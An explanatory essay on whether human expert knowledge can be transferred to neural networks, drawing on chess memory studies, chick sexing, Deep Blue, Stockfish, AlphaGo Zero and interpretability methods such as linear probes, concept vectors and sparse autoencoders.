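# Can Human Expert Knowledge Be Transferred to Neural Networks, and What Must the Two Share?

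## What do experts know, and how much of it can they say?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Programs built on them play chess and Go far better than any human, and human experts have spent centuries writing down how to play both games well. Knowledge transfer is the attempt to teach a network what human experts know, for example from a grandmaster's book, or to teach experts what a network has learned. It succeeds if the learner then does better on cases it has not seen before. Both directions are difficult because people pass on knowledge mostly in words, while networks store it as patterns of numbers. A good deal of what human experts know was also never in words.

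The knight outpost is a small example of the difficulty. A chess teacher tells a pupil to put her knight on d5 because d5 is an outpost. An outpost is a square, usually in the opponent's half of the board, that a friendly pawn guards and no enemy pawn can attack. For White, d5 is an outpost if a white pawn stands on c4 or e4 and no black pawn can ever stand on c6 or e6. Black then has to give up a piece, rather than a less valuable pawn, to remove the knight. The grandmaster Aron Nimzowitsch gave this and related ideas an explicit vocabulary in the 1920s. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, point out that many of his principles had antecedents in earlier practice, so good players were acting on some of them before there were words for teaching them.

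The teacher's sentence is useful only to a pupil who already understands a good deal. She has to know that pawns capture diagonally, so a black pawn on c6 would attack d5 and one on d6 would not. She has to notice which pawns are absent, which beginners rarely do, and remember that pawns never move backwards, so one that has gone past can't come back to help. The teacher took all of this for granted but could have explained it if asked. He would have had more trouble explaining, for example, how much this particular outpost is worth or whether to give up a bishop for it.

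Verbal knowledge is what an expert can state in words, such as a rule, a principle or a named pattern. Tacit knowledge is what an expert can use but cannot fully state. The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." The usual example is recognizing faces, since most people can pick a friend out of a crowd without knowing how they do it. Polanyi also held that all knowledge has tacit roots, which would mean that no written rule is ever complete. Whether or not that is true in general, it fits the example of the pupil and her outpost.

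### What a chess master sees

Psychologists have tried to measure how much of chess skill is tacit, starting with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in the 1940s. He studied how players of different strengths choose a move. Gobet (1998) recounts in *Expert Memory* that these players hardly differed in how much they searched, meaning how far they looked ahead through possible moves and replies and how many positions they considered. The masters spent their time on better moves, while weaker players worked out the consequences of bad ones.

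A later case points the same way. Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The psychologist Neil Charness tested one player twice, nine years apart. In that time the man's rating rose from about 1,600 to a little over 2,400, which would give him an expected score of about 0.99 against his earlier self. According to Gobet, he had become quicker and more selective about which first moves to examine, but the size and depth of his search had barely changed despite this large gain. Generalizing from one player is risky.

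De Groot's explanation of where the better moves come from began with a memory test. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for a few seconds, then took it away and asked them to rebuild it. His grandmaster put back 93 percent of the pieces on average, while his weakest subject, a strong club player, put back barely half.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a control that made it famous. They tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner on twenty positions from published games and eight made by scattering the pieces of real positions at random over the board. After seeing a real middle-game position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. On the scrambled boards, the stronger players no longer did better, and all three did worse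 than the beginner had done on real ones. The master's advantage in memory therefore depended on the pieces being arranged in ways that occur in chess.

Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player recognizes and remembers as single items. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed the players rebuilding positions from memory and timed the gaps between pieces. They also had the players copy positions that stayed in view, and noted each glance back at the original. Pieces that a player placed between one glance and the next usually followed each other in under two seconds, and they tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a color. In the memory task, successive pieces placed more than two seconds apart had much weaker ties. The master's chunks were rather ordinary. Of the 77 that Chase and Simon counted, 60 were pawn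 chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one color.

The theory assumed that everyone holds about the same number of chunks in short-term memory and that masters just have bigger ones, but the master in the study also recalled more chunks (7.7 per middle-game position, against 5.3 for the beginner). The study also had only one player at each level. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, re-examined the findings with 26 players. They used a computer screen instead of a wooden set, because the number of pieces that fit in a hand might have limited the size of the original chunks. In their results, "expert" means the rating class just below master.

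| Group | Mean Elo | Real positions recalled | Scrambled positions recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 2453 | 92.0% | 19.0% |
| Experts (9) | 2148 | 57.1% | 13.8% |
| Class A (12) | 1869 | 32.2% | 12.4% |

The main result held up. Masters' small advantage on scrambled boards is not statistically significant here, but it recurs across studies. Gobet puts recall on these boards at 5.5 pieces for masters and 2.6 for the weakest players, and explains that someone who knows very many patterns will find a few by chance even on a scrambled board.

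The masters' chunks were also much larger than those found in 1973, and Gobet and Simon revised the theory to fit. They proposed that when a master sees a pattern often, it grows into a template. A template has a core of about a dozen pieces that are in the same places in every position of a certain type, plus slots that the player can fill within seconds with the details that vary. A master who recognizes the type needs to hold in memory only the template and its filled slots. This would explain why, in Gobet and Clarkson's *Chunks in expert memory* (2004), most players rebuilt a position from no more than three chunks.

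Much of what a chess master has stored is apparently tied to particular squares, whereas a word like "outpost" applies to any suitable square. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this by showing players mirror images of real positions. A left-right reflection keeps every attack and defense intact and changes only where the pieces stand, yet masters' recall fell from 77.3 to 62.9 percent, and weaker players' recall fell too. Swapping the two colors' sides of the board, without the left-right flip, made no reliable difference. Not all of a master's knowledge can be tied to particular squares, since recall of the reflected boards stayed far above recall of scrambled ones. The result also lends support to an old estimate that a master knows some 50,000 chunks, about as many as the words an educated adult knows. Dennis Holding had argued for a figure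 nearer 2,500, assuming that one pattern could serve in many places.

Chess has nothing like a dictionary of those 50,000 items. When masters talk through a position, they mention the opening it came from and the main plans, but almost never the small clusters of pieces that the timing experiments identify. Gobet and Simon relay two possible explanations, that the clusters are too obvious to a master to be worth mentioning or that masters have no words for them. The difference matters for teaching, because masters can describe an obvious cluster when asked, but not one they have no words for. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, and each may well be true of different clusters.

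### Words before and after the board

Verbal descriptions can still be useful. Cooke, Atlas and colleagues (1993), in *Role of High-Level Knowledge in Memory for Chess Positions*, gave experienced players a verbal description of a position either before or after they saw it. Players who heard the description first remembered the position better. The description evidently changed what they took in while looking at the board, because if it had only helped them guess at pieces they had missed, it should have worked just as well afterwards. In another experiment, Cooke and colleagues showed players up to nine positions in a row before asking them to reconstruct any. Players reconstructed several at better than chance, which is hard to explain if short-term memory has to hold a handful of small chunks for every board.

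Cooke and colleagues concluded that players use knowledge more abstract than chunks. Gobet argues instead that when the description comes first, players can find the right template immediately and use the remaining seconds for the details. On his reading, the description helps because the player already has the template. On both readings, the description helped people who had seen such positions many times, and the experiment can't show whether it would have helped a beginner.

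A second line of evidence for the role of words comes from *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, a 2017 study of 79 players by Lane and Chang. The players took a chess memory test and a separate test of what they could state about openings and strategy. The two scores correlated at .67, and stated knowledge still accounted for 16 percent of the variation in memory after controlling for how much each person had played and studied. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* shows how a concept could help memory, using the example of a "bad bishop," a bishop shut in by its own pawns because they stand on squares of its color. Two boards can both contain a bad bishop and look nothing alike, so a player who knows the concept can organize positions that match no pattern they have stored. The correlation suggests that stated knowledge helps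 memory, but people who learn patterns quickly may also learn terms quickly, and the players estimated part of their own experience from memory.

However, Gobet reports an experiment by Robbins and colleagues in which chess players had to do a second task while studying a position. A verbal task hardly affected their recall, but a task that occupied visual and spatial memory cut performance by more than two thirds. Chess players evidently take in a board mostly without words. A verbal description can guide this process but seems a poor substitute for it.

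### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

Chess leaves it unclear what words can do for someone who has no store of patterns, but a study of chick sexing gives a better idea. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, when the only visible difference is a bump the size of a pinhead, the "bead," inside the vent. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that, by their own account, they often have no idea how they decide and simply look and "see" a male or a female, so their knowledge seems purely tacit.

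Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, suspected otherwise. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a textbook figure of male and female chicks without finding the difference. The two psychologists then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they could see for themselves that the bead bulges outward in males and is flat or curves inward in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy," so part of the rule was already known. Yet none of the sexers they interviewed could remember seeing such a simple diagram in training. They had learned on live birds, with an expert checking their judgments.

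The psychologists then wrote the rule on a single sheet. Readers were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, look between or just above their ends, and judge whether the swelling there was round like a ball, or pointed or flat. Students and faculty with no experience of chicks judged 18 pictures, read the sheet for about a minute, and judged the pictures again in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent. Sixteen people who got no instruction fell from 59.0 to 54.1 percent. Five professionals scored 72 percent on the same pictures, which a poultry scientist had originally chosen to show rare and difficult types.

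The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the averages. Before instruction, the pictures that novices got wrong had little overlap with the ones that professionals got wrong (a correlation of .21 across pictures). After instruction the correlation was .82, so both groups were making mistakes on much the same pictures. The novices seem to have acquired a large part of what the experts were actually using, at least for photographs.

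A minute of instruction helped so much because the novices could already tell a bulge from a hollow, and only needed to learn that the difference mattered and where to apply it. People can make this distinction without training, and from almost any angle, because an outward curve stays an outward curve when the viewpoint shifts. They are much worse at judging exact lengths or degrees of curvature. Most of the novices had started with a nearly correct rule, taking a prominent bead as the sign of a male, which failed whenever a male's bead was small or a female's was large. Biederman and Shiffrar give a second example, a rule for tanks that anyone who can see a notch can use at once: if the rear of the turret is completely curved, without notches, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact.

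The novices had not become chick sexers. Handling a live chick takes delicate fingers, and a sexer can press the bead to make its shape clearer, which nobody can do with a photograph. The professionals also needed two to six years to reach their best, and spent much of that time on very rare types in which the simple contrast does not show. A sentence had covered the common cases, but for the rest the sexers still seem to have relied on many remembered examples, much as chess masters do.

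Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, looked at the same process with teachers who had only just learned what they were teaching. One person studied 50 drawings of invented creatures and worked out which belonged to a species, for instance "flowers with purple petals or thorns." That person then explained the species to a partner in a chatroom, and both sorted 50 new drawings. The partners, who had seen no labeled examples, came within 5.3 percentage points of their teachers on average and tended to repeat their own teacher's mistakes. Some of the larger gaps arose where a teacher missed the plain word, as when one described bugs without wings as "like a worm." But the experimenters had built every creature from parts that mostly have English names, so this is about the most favorable case possible for teaching in words, and a master's chunks are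 closer to the least favorable.

### What a network has in place of words

Suppose a neural network takes the novice's place. A network turns one list of numbers into another. For chess, the input can be a set of 8-by-8 grids, one for each kind of piece, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. The output can be a score for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. The network computes the output from the input in successive steps of arithmetic, called layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as turning every negative number into zero. The layer's output is *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of numbers it receives, *W* and *b* contain the weights and *f* is the simple function. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the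 outputs come close to the desired ones.

A layer's activations are the numbers *h* it produces for a given position. A representation is the way a mind or a network encodes its inputs internally. In a network, it is the space of these activations, where each position has its own point. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as "a pawn attacks this square." A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge, usually built from several features. The core of the knight outpost needs three: a knight stands on the square, a friendly pawn guards it, and no enemy pawn can ever attack it. A programmer could check for these features in a few lines of code, but nobody can write a comparable test for whether the outpost is worth a bishop.

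A network's output on its own is something like a master's first impression of a position. Chess programs such as AlphaZero add search: the network proposes promising moves, and the program looks ahead through them. This resembles the division de Groot found in people, but the network and the master don't necessarily detect the same features. None of the network's weights is labeled "outpost." Biederman and Shiffrar could rely on their readers having human vision, but a teacher writing for a network can't assume that it processes what it is shown as a person would.

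Moving knowledge between experts and networks therefore raises three questions. First, can the words be given to the network, as rules, labels or text, so that it plays better in positions it has never seen? Programmers first tried writing the rules in by hand, with disappointing results, but there are other methods. Second, does a network learn the concept of an outpost just from playing? Third, how much must the teacher's and the learner's representations overlap in the distinctions they can express before a word from one is useful to the other?

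## What happened when expert knowledge was written into game programs?

Long before neural networks played chess well, programmers wrote expert knowledge into a chess program's evaluation function. This is a formula that turns a position into one number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. The program needs this number because it can rarely search to the end of the game. It looks as far ahead as time allows, applies the formula to the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best number for its side if both sides play well.

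To build the formula, strong players name the features that matter. The usual ones are material (the total value of the pieces), mobility (how many squares they can move to), king safety and passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn ahead of them on their own file or the files next to it. A programmer then writes a test for each feature, gives it a weight and adds up the results:

*E* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

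Each *f* is White's count of a feature minus Black's, and each *w* is the worth of one unit of it, measured in pawns.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on c4, f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a bishop on f8 and pawns on a5, b7, f7, g7 and h7. The weights in this table are made up for the example.

| Feature | White | Black | Made-up weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
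| Material (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3) | 7 | 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mobility of the knight or bishop | 8 | 5 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| Pawns sheltering the king | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Passed pawns | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Knight outposts | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | | | | −0.75 |

The formula puts Black ahead by three quarters of a pawn. If an outpost were worth 1.50 instead of 0.50, the total would be +0.25 and the program would rate White ahead. The evaluation therefore depends on the outpost's worth, which a chess teacher finds hard to explain. Even the definition loses detail when it is written as code. A simple test would check that Black has no pawns on the c- and e-files, but would not account for the pawns on b7 and f7, which could still reach c6 or e6 by capturing something there.

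### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

The IBM computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, used a sum of this kind with about 8,000 features, including outposts. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe one group of features in detail in *Deep Blue*. Chess books teach that a rook belongs on an open file, one with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's version of this advice depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities), how well the enemy guarded the file (4), whether the rook's own side had a pawn there (2), how many rooks were in front of their own pawns (3) and how central the file was (4). Each of the 192 combinations had its own entry in a table.

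As an exception, a rook blocked by a pawn got about half the value of an open file if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues say that this detail was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

The team added many of the features after seeing the program make mistakes. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, they raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed problems they had noticed in those games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Because the formula was built into the chips, a missing feature could be awkward to add later. The chips of an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, had no test for bishops on opposite colors, which chess players know make a draw much more likely. The team patched this in software, which slowed the whole program.

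Even when builders wrote the rules by hand, they had begun to leave some of the weights to learning. The team set most of the weights by hand, but they also tried an automatic tool on those for the pawns sheltering the king and found that their values were systematically too low. They raised these values before the 1997 match, and there is some evidence that this improved play. An older machine, Deep Thought, had used a program to adjust its weights to some 868 grandmaster games in 1988, according to a note by its programmer in *DT eval tune*.

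The builders of expert systems often met this kind of trouble. These programs, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, such as a doctor's rules for diagnosing infections. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down the rules, ran them on real cases and brought the mistakes back to the specialist. This took a very long time, because specialists left out whatever they took for granted and often remembered an exception only when they saw a case go wrong. They couldn't explain some of their judgments at all. The field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Even one good rule can take a lot of work. The one-page rule for sexing chicks needed two psychologists and a man with 50 years of practice. Deep Blue needed thousands of rules, and Campbell and colleagues admit that the tuning was "far from complete" when the machine beat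 Kasparov.

### Stockfish deletes its formula

The volunteers who wrote Stockfish, a free chess program, avoided part of the bottleneck by testing weights instead of trusting anyone's opinion about them. They could have the old and new versions of the program play thousands of games against each other and keep the winner. Experts still supplied the chess concepts.

On August 6, 2020, the developers added a small neural network called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network") that could replace the formula inside the same search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two trials. In 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network scored 63 percent against the version with the formula, a lead of about 93 Elo. In another 40,000 games with more time and computing power, the lead was 89 Elo. The comparison is unusually clean because the two versions differed only in how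 they judged a position. That September, Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the next full release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor.

Stockfish kept the formula in a minor role for three more years, using it when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough answer was good enough. The developers removed it in July 2023, and users soon discussed the change in a chess forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023). The formula took up about a quarter of the program's code, and deleting it weakened the program by roughly 2 Elo in each of three tests of 100,000 games. In Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers wrote that it was "probably the best of its class" but no longer mattered for the program's strength. They had also hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it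 hadn't. The project's documentation, in Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, puts the formula about 250 Elo behind the network, which means an expected score of 19 percent against it. The first release without the formula was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

### Go with and without human games

Hand-written evaluation worked much less well in Go than in chess. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and many researchers thought no formula could judge a position reliably. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from human games instead. Game records are a different kind of expert knowledge from rules. They show the moves experts made, which reflect whatever tacit knowledge went into them, but not the experts' reasons.

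Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It was right 57.0 percent of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. Hand-made features contributed little, since the network was still right 55.7 percent of the time with only the stones and recent moves as input.

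The team then improved the network by having it play against versions of itself, and the improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Yet the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the improved network to settle on a single best one. The search needs several good candidates, so the human habit was apparently more useful. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1.

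AlphaGo Zero, a year later, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network whose weights were random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move (**p**) and an estimate of who will win (*v*). A search guided by the network then looks ahead and produces better move probabilities (**π**). The program plays against itself using the search, and records the result of each game as *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the network's weights *θ* to make this quantity as small as possible:

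*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and the last keeps the weights from growing too large. A better network strengthens the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate, so the program can keep improving without a human teacher.

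After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, reaching 60.4 percent accuracy on games from the Go server, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training. A network can be better at predicting human moves without being better at Go, because predicting those moves perfectly includes predicting the mistakes.

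However, the human-trained network in that experiment was not trained further through self-play. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used hand-made features. The ratings below come from a tournament DeepMind ran among its own programs and some older ones.

| Program | Started from human games | Hand-made features | Elo |
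|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | no | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | no | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat Master 89–11 in a match with longer thinking times. This shows that a program could play this well without learning from human games, but not that the human games held Master back, since the two programs differed in several ways at once.

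The same method then worked in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which also began with random weights. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) credits AlphaZero with showing that a network trained purely by self-play could surpass the strongest programs with hand-written evaluation.

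### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concludes from this history that methods built on human knowledge are eventually overtaken by methods that can use far more computation. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, which makes adding human knowledge look like the best way to improve a program. It helps at first, but then progress levels off. Search and learning are the two methods that seem able to keep making use of more computation without limit. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

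He also makes the stronger claim that the contents of minds are too complex to write down at all. If so, better interviews with experts would have done little to relieve the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and researchers should build in only methods for discovering things.

Stockfish and AlphaGo Zero fit this account well, but Deep Blue is a more doubtful case. Sutton attributes its victory to "massive, deep search," while Campbell and colleagues say its complex evaluation function was also critical. They report that after losing in 1996, they considered the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation. But they also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the 1997 result who is right.

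One objection to Sutton is that programs trained without human games still contain many human choices. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that a position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, which was used in training. The researchers also chose the network's design, which mattered a great deal. When they trained several designs on the same games, two changes to AlphaGo Lee's design gained about 600 Elo each, together far more than the gap between Master and Zero.

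More recently, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero. The new network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer relates every part of its input to every other part, and it needs information about where each part is. An earlier chess transformer had treated the squares as one long line, so opposite corners of the board counted as far apart, even though a bishop can cross between them in one move. The new design lets the network learn which squares are connected in a given position, and it added over 100 Elo.

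Sutton could reasonably reply that his argument doesn't apply to most of these choices, because they made it easier for the networks to learn without specifying what good play looks like. AlphaGo Zero's network design came from image recognition, not from Go masters, and the new Leela network still has to learn the geometry of chess.

Recent versions of Stockfish are harder for him to explain away. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gave the network new "threat inputs." The developer sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, describes these as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the second's square. The tests reported there imply gains of about 2 to 14 Elo, depending on the hardware and the time per game. Stockfish 19 dropped redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. An attack on a piece is among the first things a beginner learns to look for, so people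 are once again telling the program which features matter, though training now sets the weights. This division of labor makes sense if experts are better at naming features than at weighting them, as the Deep Blue team's experience suggests.

### Knowledge that was not needed

The rules are the most valuable item on AlphaGo Zero's list. They let the program simulate any sequence of moves exactly and determine with certainty who had won, so it could play 4.9 million games in three days. The results from chess and Go show that a program can become very strong without expert knowledge when it has a perfect simulator. They are weak evidence about fields without one, such as medicine, where a doctor can't treat the same patient a million times to see which drug works best. In those fields, expert knowledge may be the best thing available.

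These results also don't show that expert knowledge can't be transferred to a network, because AlphaGo Zero's designers deliberately left it out. When people did try to transfer it, they partly succeeded. AlphaGo learned enough from human games to predict most expert moves in positions it had never seen, and in the later experiment, the network trained on human games was stronger than the self-taught one early in training.

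Even Stockfish's discarded formula may have been used to train neural networks. An early training guide, Stockfish NNUE, instructed volunteers to score a huge number of positions using the old formula combined with search, then train a new network to reproduce the scores. A network trained this way can become better than the formula because each score takes into account positions several moves ahead. In the next round, volunteers used the network instead of the formula to generate a smaller set of scores with a deeper search.

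It is hard to say how much of the first networks' strength came from the experts' features and how much from the search. But anything the networks learned from the experts reached them only as scores. Stockfish's developers now have a Leela network score the training positions instead.

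## How can one tell whether a network holds a human concept?

A network trained to reproduce scores could have formed the concept of an outpost, because outposts affect who wins. It could also have learned to reproduce the scores well without that concept. Researchers can't tell which from the network's unlabeled weights, so they run it on many positions, record its activations and look for the concept there. They usually use a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict one concept from the activations of one layer.

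### A probe worked by hand

To probe for outposts, a researcher first needs positions labeled +1 if White has a knight outpost and −1 if not. A program usually does the labeling, since doing it by eye would take far too long, and researchers have reused the tests in old hand-written evaluation formulas for this purpose. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, took many of their concepts from Stockfish's formula.

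The researcher then records the activations *z* for each position and looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring *w*·*z* + *b* as close as possible to the label. Real layers have hundreds of activations, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose four positions give these:

| Position | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Outpost? | Equation for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | yes | 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* = 1 |
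| B | 1 | 3 | yes | *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ + *b* = 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | no | 2*w*₁ + *b* = −1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | no | 2*w*₂ + *b* = −1 |

Neither activation is enough by itself to identify an outpost. For example, *z*₁ is higher in C, which has no outpost, than in B, which has one. The equations for C and D make *w*₁ and *w*₂ equal. If both are *w*, the equation for A becomes 4*w* + *b* = 1 and the one for C becomes 2*w* + *b* = −1, so *w* = 1 and *b* = −3. The probe is *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 3, and a positive result means "outpost." With thousands of real positions, no weights fit perfectly, so a computer finds the weights that give the smallest total squared error.

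The probe then has to work on new positions. Suppose two more positions with outposts have activations (3, 2) and (1.5, 1). The probe gives them +2 and −0.5, so it misses the second, even though it fitted all four training examples.

Even high accuracy on new positions must be compared with a baseline. One baseline is a probe trained on the raw input, the grids that show where the pieces stand. If that probe is as accurate, the network may have added nothing. McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's inner layers than from its input. Another baseline is a probe on the same network before training.

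### From a direction to an effect

The probe in the example divides the plane along the line *z*₁ + *z*₂ = 3, with outposts on one side. Its weights (1, 1) form an arrow at right angles to that line, pointing toward the outposts. Been Kim and colleagues call such an arrow a concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Researchers can choose the concept after training the network, because a set of examples is enough to define it.

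Their method also estimates what the concept does to the output. Let *h*(*z*) be the output that the rest of the network computes from this layer, and let *v* be the concept vector scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is the derivative along *v*:

*S* = ∇*h*(*z*) · *v*

This is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move in the concept's direction. Suppose the output is White's evaluation and *h*(*z*) = 0.4*z*₁ + 0.2*z*₂. Since *v* is about (0.71, 0.71), *S* is about 0.42, so moving the activations in the "outpost" direction improves White's evaluation. If instead *h*(*z*) = 0.4*z*₁ − 0.4*z*₂, the two terms cancel and *S* is zero. The probe would still detect outposts from this layer as well as before, but the output would not depend on what it detects.

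Almost any direction has some effect on the output, so a single value of *S* means little. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages *S* over all the inputs a network puts in one class, then uses a standard significance test to compare the average with the result from random images.

### Features without labels

Probes and concept vectors can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small extra network that turns the activations *z* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, then rebuilds *z* from that list:

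*f* = max(0, *Az* + *a*)  and  *ẑ* = *Df* + *d*

Training adjusts *A*, *a*, *D* and *d* to make ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ*Σ*f*ᵢ small. The first term is the error in rebuilding *z*. The second penalizes every nonzero number in *f*, so only a few are active for any one position. Each column of *D* is then a direction in activation space, much like a concept vector but without a name. To name it, a researcher looks at the positions where the matching number in *f* is highest. If nearly all of them contain an outpost, the feature may be the network's version of an outpost.

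That last step requires judgment. The researcher also chooses the length of *f* and the penalty *λ*, and different choices can split one concept into several features or merge several into one. So an unlabeled feature needs the same checks as a probe. A project that taught new ideas to grandmasters used a related tool, concept vectors with few nonzero entries.

### What a probe's score can hide

The perfect fit in the worked example is weak evidence that the network holds the concept, because the probe could have fitted almost any set of labels. There are 16 ways to mark four positions "yes" or "no," and for these four a straight line can separate the answers in 14 of them. The two exceptions group A with D and B with C, the pairs at opposite corners of a rectangle.

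In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a test for this worry, called a control task. They gave each word in a language dataset a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels meant nothing, the probe could succeed only by memorizing them. A score of 95 percent on the real concept is weak evidence that the network holds it if the probe also scores 90 percent on random labels, but much stronger evidence if the probe scores only 55 percent on them.

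The choice of examples matters too. If every outpost in the collection comes from the same opening, the probe may learn to recognize the opening instead of the outpost. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from published probes that try to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. For statements comparing two numbers, simple counts of words and letter sequences predict the answer at least 97 percent of the time without any language model, so a high probe score on those statements is weak evidence. But probes trained on them were also right 97 percent of the time about Spanish–English translations, where the counts did no better than guessing.

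Testing a probe on new material can also expose its flaws. A probe on the model Llama-2-70B, trained on statements about where cities are, was right only 37 percent of the time when "not" was added to the statements, which is worse than chance. A probe trained on city statements both with and without "not" reached 99 percent on negated statements about translations. Both probes used the same model, so the first had apparently picked up something other than truth.

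Garg suggests placing every score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the whole input:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe at the floor has recovered nothing, however high its raw score.

Low scores can also mislead, because a linear probe assumes that the concept lies along a straight line in activation space. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. As training continued, a linear probe got worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. Yet the rebuilt positions showed whether White had a queen as accurately as before, so the 32 numbers must have held that information. A probe with layers of its own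 detected it much better. But flexible probes are also better at memorizing, and researchers still disagree about which kind to trust.

Another experiment by the same two researchers shows that a concept's presence in a network can reveal little about its usefulness. They retrained Stockfish's network without any positions in which only one player had both bishops, and the program lost about 22 Elo. When they instead left out positions in which only one player had both knights, it lost about 10. Chess books also value the pair of bishops more. But probes on the normal network detected both concepts with nearly the same accuracy, so they couldn't show which one mattered more. Across the six concepts tested, the correlation between linear probe accuracy and Elo loss was .69, which is moderate and based on very few cases.

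One can test for a concept by changing the activations of a trained network and seeing whether its output changes in the way one would expect from the concept. This usually takes less computation than retraining a network for every concept. The best-known examples are a 2022 study of the board game Othello and a 2024 study of chess, and other researchers have since tested both.

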